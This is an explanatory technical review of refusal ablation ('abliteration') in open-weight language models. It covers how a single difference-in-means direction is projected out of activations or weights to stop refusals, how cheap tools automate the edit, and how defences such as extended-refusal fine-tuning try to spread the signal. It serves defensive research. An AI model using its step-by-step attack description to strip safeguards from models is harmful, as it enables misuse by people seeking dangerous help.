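# Spreading a language model's refusal signal across many directions to resist activation ablation

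## Refusal directions, ablation and what it means to spread a signal

Refusal ablation stops a large language model from declining harmful requests by deleting one component of its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It works because safety training tends to make a chat model's refusals depend on a signal along a single direction in the space of those activations. Several research groups have tried to make refusal harder to delete, many of them by getting the model to carry the signal along several directions. Judging whether they succeeded requires distinguishing the number of directions from the number of activations the signal occupies, because a signal can occupy many activations and still vanish when an attacker removes one direction.

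### Activations and refusal training

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update from it and adds that update to it. An activation is the vector's value at one layer and one token position. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) uses OLMo-2-1B as a case study, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

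Refusal training usually means showing the model harmful prompts paired with refusals, then adjusting its weights (the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes) until it produces refusals of its own. This training constrains only what the model writes, so how it internally represents the difference between requests to answer and requests to decline is a by-product. Researchers mostly look for this representation at the end of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request, and the first token of the reply often determines whether the model refuses or answers.

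### The difference in means and the projection

The usual way to find the signal is very simple. Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of benign ones, record the activation for each at the same layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

$$\rho = \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}$$

Over enough prompts, this difference in means averages out most of the variation in topic, length and phrasing, leaving whatever consistently separates harmful prompts from benign ones. If the two sets differ in several unrelated ways, though, it blends those differences into one vector that may not match any of them.

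Dividing $\rho$ by its own length gives a unit vector $r$. The dot product $h \cdot r$ then measures how far an activation $h$ extends along $r$, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, the result is $h' = (0, 4)$. The new activation has no component along $r$, since $h' \cdot r = h \cdot r - (h \cdot r)(r \cdot r) = 0$, and everything perpendicular to $r$ is unchanged. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, ablation sets the component along one direction to zero and leaves the other 2,047 dimensions unchanged, which helps explain why an ablated model can still write code or translate about as well as before.

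An attacker can do this while the model runs or build it into the weights. A layer adds to the residual stream by multiplying an intermediate vector $x$ by a matrix $W$. Replacing $W$ with $(I - rr^\top)W$ applies the same projection to everything the layer adds. If the attacker edits every matrix that writes to the stream this way, the stream never acquires a component along $r$, which has the same effect as ablating at every layer and every token. The result is an ordinary model file that anyone can copy and run. Hobbyists call the weight edit abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

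In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 popular open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction was enough to control refusal in each. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The second result is good evidence that later layers use this direction to produce refusals. Activations could also differ between harmful and harmless prompts along a direction that is only a side effect of refusal or of the topic, but adding such a direction would have no particular effect.

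Arditi and colleagues presented the result as an existence proof. They chose among candidate directions using heuristics that they did not think were optimal, and warned that larger or untested models might behave differently. They also left open what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect when someone adds or removes it, but the model might be representing harm, danger, or a concept with no simple English name. Although the direction is called "single", a model can contain more than one, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

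### Who can make the edit

Ablation requires access to a model's activations or weights, so a customer who can only use the model through a company's website cannot perform it. The company can also filter inputs, watch for abuse and cut off accounts. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download, has none of these protections. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes one of the newer defences, describes a threat model that suits the whole field. The attacker has the weights, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited offline computing time. The defender can only alter the model before release and never sees the prompts the attacker will use.

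The attacker has an advantage because they can compute the refusal direction again on the defended model, a step known as re-estimation. A defence that works only against the direction found in the original, undefended model therefore offers little protection, because an attacker has no reason to use the old estimate.

The attack is also cheap. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under five dollars, and the edit requires no gradient descent or examples of harmful answers for the model to imitate. Others have since automated it, and one program, Heretic, reduces the job to a single command. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models with their safety training stripped out, producers published about 89 original models of this sort a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

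Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story on WXXI News. The story also cites research by NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, which found that abliterated models on the site now outnumber those that lost their safeguards by other means.

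Other counts are larger or smaller depending on what they include:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | Models listed as abliterated | May 2026 | over 6,000 |
| 10a Labs | Original uncensored models, any method | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | The same plus repackaged copies, merges and datasets | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360 |

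The count of originals across all methods is lower than the count of abliterated models alone, probably because the second count includes copies. 10a Labs found that others repackage each original 2.4 times on average, typically compressing it to run on home computers, and a search of the site's listings would pick up many of those copies. The survey also relied on a single pass by a language model to sort repositories, with no human check on its accuracy. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* gave a still broader figure in October 2026, citing a study by the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism that found more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. These numbers measure different things, and only the NPR pair supports a claim about growth in ablation itself, which was roughly tenfold in about two years.

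Ablated versions also appear sooner after a new model's release. The average wait was more than 24 days in 2024 and is now under three, according to Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, which cites the same study. Tech Against Terrorism scored models out of 100 on how consistently they refused requests that a terrorist might make, weighting by severity. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, while an abliterated version scored about 3.

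Not everyone reads these numbers as a measure of harm. Yacine Jernite, who heads machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful", since refusals block useful work too. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. Whether or not ablated models are harmful, deleting them once they are online does little, because copies survive on other accounts and sites. Anyone who wants open models to keep refusing has to build that in before release, which is the purpose of the defences.

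### A different threat: harmful fine-tuning

Defences against ablation mostly do not address harmful fine-tuning, another well-known way to strip safety training from an open model. The attacker trains the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. This requires suitable data and the means to run a training job, but no knowledge of refusal directions. Gradient descent can change any weight in the model, so it can weaken a refusal signal however many directions carry it, or change later layers so that they no longer respond to it.

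Brugere and colleagues leave harmful fine-tuning out of their tests, treating it as a separate threat with its own defences and evaluations. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but an attacker can use either method. A model that withstands ablation perfectly may still lose its refusals after an afternoon of fine-tuning, in which case the defence has added only the difference in effort between the two attacks. Fine-tuning does seem to take more effort. In the 10a Labs data, people who used Heretic published 4.6 models each on average, against 2.1 for those who fine-tuned on data with the refusals filtered out, and far fewer of the Heretic users stopped after a single model. The extra effort may not matter to someone determined to modify one particular model.

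### Subspaces, rank and stable rank

Testing whether a defence has spread the refusal signal requires a way to count directions. A harmful prompt's refusal residual is its activation minus the average benign activation. Labunets stacks these residuals as the rows of a matrix, one per prompt. The average of the rows is exactly the difference in means that the standard attack uses, but the matrix also retains the variation between prompts, which the attack discards.

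A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two independent directions give a plane. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains all its rows. Rank is a poor way to count refusal directions because it counts even the slightest variation as a full direction. Real activations always vary at least a little in every direction, so a matrix of activations from 60 prompts will almost always have rank 60, regardless of how the model represents refusal.

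Singular values say how much each direction matters. The largest one, $\sigma_1$, comes from the direction along which the rows have the greatest total squared length, and $\sigma_1^2$ is that total. The next comes from the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on down. Stable rank adds up the squares and divides by the biggest:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

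If the singular values are 10, 1 and 1, the rank is 3 because all three are nonzero. The stable rank is $(100 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.02$, so the signal effectively lies in one direction. The reciprocal, $1/1.02$, is the leading direction's share of the sum of the squared singular values, about 98%. The stable rank is always between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

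Measuring the residuals from the benign average matters because subtracting the harmful prompts' own average would remove their shared displacement from the matrix, and ablation targets that displacement.

In OLMo-2-1B, Labunets measured stable ranks of about 1 to 3 across several sets of 60 harmful prompts. The stable rank could have been as high as 60, so the sample size does not explain the low values. The result comes from one small model, but a stable rank of 2 means that half of the total squared displacement lies along a single direction in a 2,048-dimensional space. This fits well with an attack that suppresses most refusals by removing one direction.

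### A worked example in three dimensions

A toy model whose activations have three coordinates illustrates the link between stable rank and whether refusal survives ablation. The model refuses whenever any coordinate exceeds 3, and every benign prompt has the activation $(0, 0, 0)$, so the refusal residual of a harmful prompt is its activation.

In **Case A**, every harmful prompt produces the activation $(4, 4, 4)$. Any one of the three coordinates is enough to trigger a refusal, which protects the model against some kinds of damage. If the first coordinate is set to zero, the activation becomes $(0, 4, 4)$ and the model still refuses. It also refuses if the second is then set to zero.

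But the attacker is not restricted to deleting coordinates. The difference in means is $(4, 4, 4)$, which as a unit vector is $r = (1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$. The component of the activation along $r$ is $12/\sqrt{3}$, and subtracting that much of $r$ gives

$$(4, 4, 4) - \frac{12}{\sqrt 3} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 1)}{\sqrt 3} = (4, 4, 4) - (4, 4, 4) = (0, 0, 0).$$

Ablation removes all three triggers at once, and the model answers every harmful prompt. The rows of the residual matrix are identical, so its rank and stable rank are both 1.

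**Case B.** Now the harmful prompts come in three kinds, equally common, at $(6, 0, 0)$, $(0, 6, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 6)$. Each prompt triggers refusal through one coordinate only, which makes the model look more fragile than in case A. The average is $(2, 2, 2)$, and so the attacker computes the same $r$ as before. For the first kind of prompt, the component along $r$ is $6/\sqrt{3}$, and ablation gives

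$$(6, 0, 0) - \frac{6}{\sqrt 3} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 1)}{\sqrt 3} = (6, 0, 0) - (2, 2, 2) = (4, -2, -2).$$

The first coordinate is still above 3 and the model refuses. By symmetry, it also refuses the other two kinds. The three singular values are equal, so the stable rank is 3.

The attacker removes the same direction in both cases, but refusals survive only in case B, where fewer coordinates carried each one. Counting coordinates is misleading because the count depends on the choice of axes, which doesn't affect a projection. If the axes are rotated so that the first points along $(1, 1, 1)$, every prompt in case A becomes roughly $(6.9, 0, 0)$, with the whole signal in one coordinate. No rotation does this for case B, because its three kinds of prompt point in different directions. Stable rank can tell the cases apart because it is computed from singular values, which don't change under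 rotation.

Case B depends on the three kinds being equally common. Suppose instead that 80% of harmful prompts are of the first kind and 10% are of each of the others. The average is then $(4.8, 0.6, 0.6)$, which points almost exactly along the first axis. Removing that direction takes the first kind from $(6, 0, 0)$ to about $(0.2, -0.7, -0.7)$, and the model answers. The two rarer kinds lose almost nothing, so the model still refuses them. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers after the attack, is 80%. The stable rank has dropped to $1/0.8 = 1.25$, although the ordinary rank is still 3 and the model's refusal rule is the same as before. A defence that adds a few unusual refusals to many similar ones would probably give a result like this.

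Case B offers limited protection even when the kinds are balanced. Its three directions protect the model against an attacker who removes one, but removing the whole three-dimensional subspace leaves nothing, just as in case A. That deletes the entire activation in the toy model, but it would delete only three dimensions out of thousands in a real one. The other two coordinates also don't help the model refuse prompts of the first kind, so an attacker interested only in those prompts can delete the first axis and get every answer they want. Stable rank describes the harmful prompts as a group, so it can be high even when refusing each prompt depends on a single direction.

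Variation across prompts is one of two ways to spread a signal so that it resists ablation. The other is for the network to rebuild the signal elsewhere. In case A, for example, a later layer might also recognise a harmful request from some feature outside the three coordinates and write a new refusal signal along a new direction. Ablation removes $r$ at every layer but leaves the new signal untouched, because it does not lie along $r$, so the model still refuses. The stable rank at the layer where the attacker took the measurement is still 1, so this kind of defence can work without changing that number. It can also fail in a way that could not be predicted from the stable rank, if the attacker re-estimates at the later layer and finds that the rebuilt signal has a single direction of its own.

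## Ordinary models have several refusal directions but can fail at one

A model can have many more directions associated with refusal than an attacker must remove to disable refusal. Researchers have found several refusal directions in ordinary chat models, which have no special defence against ablation, yet removing just one is often enough to make the model answer most harmful requests. Causal redundancy would protect a model, because it means refusal still works when an attacker removes any one of the directions carrying it. Having many directions does not guarantee causal redundancy, because the model may need all of them at once to refuse.

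### Removing one direction

The most direct test is in Coalson and Hong's *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026). They gave 200 harmful prompts to four ordinary open models, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemma models, then repeated the prompts with the difference-in-means direction removed from the activations. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful.

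| Model | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 60.0% |

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with different prompts and a different judge. Across seven models, the attack success rate rose from 0.3–9.1% before the edit to 53–80% after it. The edit had this effect even though refusal, the paper argues, has several dimensions.

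The direction also matters when nobody edits the model. Coalson and Hong found that six jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusal, all weakened the activation along this direction, by up to 83%. They call ordinary models fail-open, an engineering term for a safety system that lets things through when a part breaks. They conclude that other directions exist but that any redundancy these provide is "not functional". Their remedy is to train a model to keep refusing without the directions it already uses.

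### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent, rather than averages, to search for refusal directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful prompts while leaving its answers to harmless ones about the same.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Starting from $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they defined a cone as every combination that uses no negative amounts:

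$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \text{ excluding the zero vector}$$

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them, and with three it is one corner of a three-dimensional space. They called it a concept cone if every direction inside it controlled refusal, which they checked by sampling 256 directions from each cone and removing them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models they tested. As the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions had little effect. This decline was smaller in larger Qwen models, possibly because their activations have room for more distinct directions (5,120 numbers in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B).

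A direction belongs in the cone only if removing it alone defeats refusal. A five-dimensional cone therefore does not provide five layers of protection, and a perfect cone contains infinitely many single points of failure.

Suppose a toy model has two coordinates and refuses when they add up to more than 5. Harmful prompts give $(4, 4)$ and benign prompts give $(0, 0)$. Deleting the first coordinate of a harmful prompt leaves $(0, 4)$, which adds up to 4, so the model answers. It also answers if we delete the second coordinate or remove any direction between the two axes. Adding 6 units along any of these directions makes the model refuse a benign prompt. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though refusal depends only on the sum of the coordinates.

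By contrast, the model in case A of the earlier example still refuses after an attacker deletes any single coordinate. Because its coordinates are redundant, none of its axes belongs to a refusal cone. A cone's dimension is therefore a poor guide to redundancy, and it doesn't give the number of mechanisms either.

### Perpendicular directions can depend on each other

Perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms, because one can depend on the other across layers. Within a layer, removing one leaves an activation's component along the other unchanged. But suppose an early layer writes a refusal signal along $r$, and a later layer reads this signal and writes a matching one along a perpendicular direction $v$. If an attacker removes $r$, the later layer receives no signal and writes nothing along $v$.

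Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence in real models. They found a working refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Write $h_l$ for the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and $h_l^{-b}$ for the activation at that layer when $b$ has been absent from every layer so far. Directions $a$ and $b$ are representationally independent if, at every layer tested,

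$$\cos(h_l, a) = \cos(h_l^{-b}, a) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_l, b) = \cos(h_l^{-a}, b)$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Under this condition, removing one direction does not change how strongly the other appears anywhere in the network. The search enforced this only approximately, by penalising violations.

The search found several directions that affected refusal, each independent of the difference in means and of every direction found before it. Removing later directions bypassed refusal less often, but still much more often than removing a random direction. Removing the first independent direction alone got answers to roughly 36% of harmful prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better, and removing four or more outperformed ordinary ablation of the difference in means.

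This is the best evidence that ordinary refusal involves more than one mechanism, but it counts against redundancy. Removing the first independent direction left the main refusal signal at about its usual strength, yet the model still answered about a third of the prompts. If the main signal were a working backup, the model would have refused them. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed fully distinct mechanisms because every search aimed at the same target responses.

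### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance. Some concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests the model cannot fulfil (such as transcribing a recording), requests too vague to answer, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

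In Gemma, the refusal directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and over-refusal. Fresh samples from a single category gave directions with average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories. Subject matter alone does not explain them either, since each category covered many topics.

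The directions for the 11 kinds of refusal are distinct but have a lot in common. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, whereas the 55 pairs here average 0.55. If the 11 directions, each scaled to length 1, form the rows of a matrix, an average that high means a single direction accounts for at least 59% of the total squared length. The stable rank, a measure of the effective number of directions, is therefore at most about 1.7. This is consistent with the low stable ranks that Labunets found for refusal residuals in OLMo.

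Joad and colleagues next amplified each direction while the model answered 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. Before the intervention, the model refused half of each group. At the strength they report for Gemma, amplifying any one of the directions made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of benign ones. They conclude that all 11 directions act like one control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

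The directions agree partly because the model refuses almost everything, which leaves little room for them to differ. At a lower strength, all 11 still produced refusal of at least 94% on harmful prompts. But over-refusal was 47% to 71% for the four directions from vague or unfulfillable requests, and at least 96% for the other seven. Some directions need a higher strength than others, although the general pattern is the same.

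The choice of direction more clearly affected how the model refused. When Joad and colleagues pushed Gemma along the direction derived from questions that treat it as a person, it cited its limits as an AI in every refusal they sampled, even when the request was for help with a crime. With directions derived from safety prompts, it mostly cited harm or illegality. The contrast was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which often gave safety reasons whichever direction the researchers used.

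To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Nearly 900 features made the top 1,000 in all 11 categories. They describe these as a shared core that drives refusal, supplemented by features that shape its style, such as ones for legal disclaimers or for terse replies that the request makes no sense. Some of the overlap may come from features that barely separate the prompts, since 1,000 is a long list for a method designed to keep most features inactive. Their steering test is more convincing because adding a combination of only ten features per category raised refusal and over-refusal much as the original directions had, while random features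 had a far weaker effect.

### What survives removal

Removing a direction gave less uniform results than adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety prompts, Gemma refused almost none of the prompts in the safety and content-policy categories but still refused 34% to 45% of the vague and unfulfillable ones. The other two models also mostly refused 30% to 50% of the prompts in those categories, but Gemma was the model that had originally refused these prompts, so the other models' figures do not isolate the effect of the removal.

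Joad and colleagues infer that these remaining refusals depend on additional directions. That may be right, but a model asked to transcribe a missing recording cannot comply even if its refusal signal is removed, and their automated classifier sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal. These are also not the refusals an attacker wants to remove.

They then tested how well each category's direction worked on prompts from all 11 categories, and compared these with directions built from a mixture. The table gives the share of prompts the model did not refuse after they removed one direction. The figures for mixtures are averages over five random draws. The filtered mixture favours short questions that had drawn clear refusals.

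| Model | Single-category directions | Even mixture | Filtered mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14% | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% to 40% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen 7B | 1% to 92% | 35% | 51% |

The main text reports 70% to 87% for the even mixture, but in the detailed results those numbers belong to other recipes, including one that draws on a single dataset. The mixtures also used a different set of benign prompts from the single-category directions, which may explain some of their advantage. Even so, a single well-chosen direction can suppress refusal broadly. In Gemma, the filtered mixture removed on average 96% of safety and content-policy refusals, compared with 35% of the rest.

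The Gemma results also show that a poorly estimated direction can easily make a model look robust. All 11 category directions failed on a model that a better-estimated direction mostly defeated, so an attack's failure with one direction does not by itself show that the model has a backup.

Geometry may explain why the category directions could induce refusal but not remove it. Suppose refusal depends on how far an activation extends along one main direction, and a category's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. Adding the category's direction has half the effect of adding the main one, so adding twice as much makes up the difference. Ablating the category's direction removes only $0.5^2$, or a quarter, of a signal that lies along the main direction, and ablation can't be made stronger because it already removes the activation's whole component along the category's direction.

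### One control or several mechanisms

The two accounts are compatible if several signals feed into one decision. In the toy model that refuses when two coordinates add up to more than 5, each coordinate could come from a different mechanism. Adding to either one causes a refusal, so the two look like a single control. Deleting either one prevents refusal, so a search for refusal directions would find both. Something similar in a real network could produce cones, independent directions and the nearly uniform effects of steering, without any redundancy.

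Other evidence of variety has the same limitation. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports that two methods for selecting the parameters most relevant to refusal agree on only 3% to 6% of their choices, yet either selection is enough to install refusal in a model. This shows that refusal can be installed in more than one way, not that a trained model contains several working copies, although the paper interprets it as redundancy. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that refusals of harmless requests, where variety is least useful for safety, vary along more directions than refusals of harmful ones, though this pattern may not be general.

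Removing more directions often helps the attacker. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) consistently found that removing several related directions succeeded more often than removing one. This shows that some refusals remain after one direction is removed, but most may already be gone. Young (2026) makes a similar point in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, that a multi-dimensional representation of refusal does not establish that an attacker needs to remove several directions.

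The strongest counterexample is Qwen 3, a family of models that reason at length before answering. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed the difference-in-means direction from four sizes of Qwen 3. The attack success rate was 80% for the 1.7B model (which already answered 20% of the prompts without any edit) and 51% for the 4B, but only 7% for the 8B and 6% for the 14B. With three other ways of estimating a single direction, the rate on the larger two was at most 23%. Removing three directions raised the 8B model's rate to 62%, and removing five raised it to 73%.

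These results are evidence against the idea that every ordinary model stops refusing when one direction is removed, but they don't make clear why the larger models resisted. The 14B model answered only 19% of prompts after losing five directions, so either its refusals involve still more directions or the method did not find the right ones. Removing only the lesser directions and leaving the main one in place worked much less well, which suggests that the lesser directions add to the main one but cannot replace it. Winninger also warns that measuring refusal is unreliable and that the experiments mostly cover one model family.

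Refusal is harder to remove from some newer models than from their predecessors, but not from all. Young tested five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model, using several direction-based attacks and 972 harmful prompts. After the attacks, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. Even the large increases don't necessarily mean that refusal occupies more directions, because changes in architecture can weaken an edit and later layers can partly compensate for it.

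Having several refusal directions sometimes makes an ordinary model's refusals harder to ablate, but not reliably. Ordinary refusal training scores the responses of an intact model, so it doesn't reward a second pathway that would matter only after an attacker removed the first.

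## Longer refusals that explain themselves

Most chat models refuse in much the same way whatever the request. They apologise, decline in a sentence and stop. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggested that this uniformity makes the refusal signal easy to remove, because a model that learns one short formula for every harmful prompt can represent refusal in one concentrated way. Their defence, extended-refusal fine-tuning, changes the text of the refusals the model learns from.

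The idea fits an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues, recounted by Labunets, that safety fine-tuning makes its largest updates on the first tokens of the reply. Spreading these updates more evenly made models more robust to jailbreaks that use fine-tuning.

### The training data

An extended refusal has three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and an ethical reason for it. If someone asks how to forge a prescription, for example, the reply might explain what prescriptions are for and how pharmacies use them, decline to help, and then point out the danger of taking a drug without medical supervision.

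The dataset has 10,000 examples, 4,289 harmful and 5,711 benign. The benign examples matter because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything. Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 3B and 1.5B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on this data.

### Refusal after ablation

Ablation cut the refusal rate of the standard Llama model from 100% to 20.7%. The extended version's rate also started at 100% but fell only to 92.7%. Across the three models, the standard versions lost about 70 to 80 percentage points and the extended versions lost at most 10. The table gives the refusal rates of the ablated extended models according to two automated judges.

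| Extended-refusal model, after ablation | Qwen2.5-14B as judge | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 96.7% | 89.3% |

The 72-point gap between the two ablated Llama models is about twice the largest gap Young found between an ordinary model and its successor. Some of Young's smaller differences had little to do with ablation. For example, the newer Qwen model refused 10.7 points more than its predecessor after the attack, but it had also refused more before the attack. Relative to that starting point, it did 2.4 points worse.

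The cause of the gap is less clear. Extended-refusal fine-tuning gives a model thousands of additional safety examples as well as a new refusal format. A control model trained on the same prompts with short refusals would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra training. Another control could put the explicit refusal before the overview, which would separate the effect of a refusal's length from that of its position.

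### What the judges counted as a refusal

Abu Shairah and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B, a general language model, as the main judge of whether each reply was a refusal. They checked its results against Llama Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe content. They reported that the two differed by no more than 4 percentage points, but their figures for the smallest model differ by 7.4 points.

Llama Guard's verdict is also a poor check on this defence. A neutral overview is meant to be safe, so if ablation removed the explicit refusal and left the overview, Llama Guard could still pass the reply. The main judge should be less likely to pass such a reply because it checks for refusals, though it might misclassify a general discussion that ends with a moral warning as a refusal.

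For the 3B model, Llama Guard passed 3.7 points more replies than the main judge counted as refusals. If both judges scored the same replies, at least 3.7% of replies counted as safe but not as refusals. Some of these may have been overviews with no refusal, although gibberish or a change of subject would produce the same result. By the same reasoning, at least 7.4% of the 1.5B model's replies counted as refusals but also as unsafe. One of the judges may have been wrong about these, or the overview may have included something harmful before the model refused, which can't happen with a one-line refusal.

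Keyword detectors would probably make the opposite mistake and record extended refusals as compliance. The one that Brugere and colleagues implemented searches the first 150 characters of a reply for 23 stock refusal phrases, and an overview could easily fill that space. An attacker who used such a detector to choose which layer to edit could also choose a poor one, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

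Scoring refusal and harm separately, as Young does, would be more informative. Brugere and colleagues also ask their judge whether a reply is coherent and whether it directly attempts to answer the request. With those questions, a judge would classify an overview without a refusal as a coherent reply that neither refuses nor answers. A developer concerned only with misuse might accept such a reply because it still withholds the help the user wanted, but it would not be evidence that refusal had survived.

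### Effects on general ability

Abu Shairah and colleagues also scored the coherence of the models' replies, tested their knowledge with the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. They report little overall loss in general performance, though some of the loss appeared only after ablation.

Those later losses could help the defender, since a damaged model is less useful to whoever removed its refusals. They also make the refusal results harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer write a good answer may seem safe. The coherence scores partly guard against this. Brugere and colleagues found no other earlier study of a defence against ablation that reported coherence scores. Neither this study nor the other earlier ones measured whether replies answered the question.

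If ablation damages an extended-refusal model more than an ordinary one, one possible reason is that the direction it removes, the difference in means, now includes features that the model uses for other tasks.

Longer refusals have a drawback for users even when no one is attacking the model. Abu Shairah and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may be longer than necessary and suggest looking for a better balance between clarity and brevity.

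### Why the distance between averages does not count directions

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals spread the signal over many dimensions of the model's activations. As evidence, they measured the distance between two centroids, the average activation on harmful prompts and the average on benign ones. This distance is simply the length of the difference in means:

$$d = \|\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}\| = \|\rho\|$$

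A longer $\rho$ means the two groups are further apart on average. Its length doesn't measure how many directions the individual harmful prompts occupy, because averaging removes the variation between them.

The earlier three-dimensional examples show that the distance can be misleading. In case A, every harmful prompt had the activation $(4, 4, 4)$, so the distance from the benign average at zero is $4\sqrt{3}$, or about 6.9. In case B, the three kinds of harmful prompt averaged $(2, 2, 2)$, so the distance is $2\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.5. Yet case B, which has a stable rank of 3, continues to refuse after ablation, while case A, which has a stable rank of 1, stops refusing.

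Measuring the distance again after ablation does not solve the problem. If $r$ is the unit vector along $\rho$, then subtracting its component from both groups leaves

$$\rho - (\rho \cdot r)\,r = 0$$

Removing $r$ makes the centroids coincide, whether or not the model still refuses. They coincide exactly if the researcher removes $r$ only at the layer where they estimated it and measures the distance there, using the same prompts and token position. Ablating $r$ at every layer also changes the inputs to later layers, so some distance may remain or reappear. That distance would show that the model still distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones in some way, but not that refusal depends on the distinction or involves more than one direction.

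Stable rank at least responds to the number of directions, but Labunets cautions that it does not measure how strongly any of them affects refusal. Measuring that requires removing directions and observing what the model does. This test matters because Coalson and Hong found that the additional refusal directions in ordinary models did not keep the models refusing once the main direction was removed.

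A model could write a different explanation for every topic and still use the same internal signal to decide whether to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes refusals that differ in style and in their activation directions but share a substantial common component.

### Spreading over positions and spreading over directions

Abu Shairah and colleagues say that their method distributes refusal over several token positions and that it disperses refusal over several latent dimensions. Brugere and colleagues mention only the token positions. Spreading a signal over many positions does not necessarily spread it over many dimensions, because the activations at all those positions can carry the signal along the same direction.

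The difference matters because the standard attack estimates the refusal direction at one token position but removes it at every position. Brugere and colleagues estimate it at the last token of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues try several positions between the user's request and the model's reply, and keep the best. In an extended refusal, the model has not yet written the overview at that point, and the explicit refusal may be dozens of tokens away.

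The table below shows three toy models, each with one activation at the end of the prompt, one during the overview and one at the start of the explicit refusal. Benign prompts give $(0, 0, 0)$ at every position, and each model refuses if any coordinate at any position exceeds 3. The last two columns show the result when an attacker estimates the refusal direction at a given position and removes it at every position.

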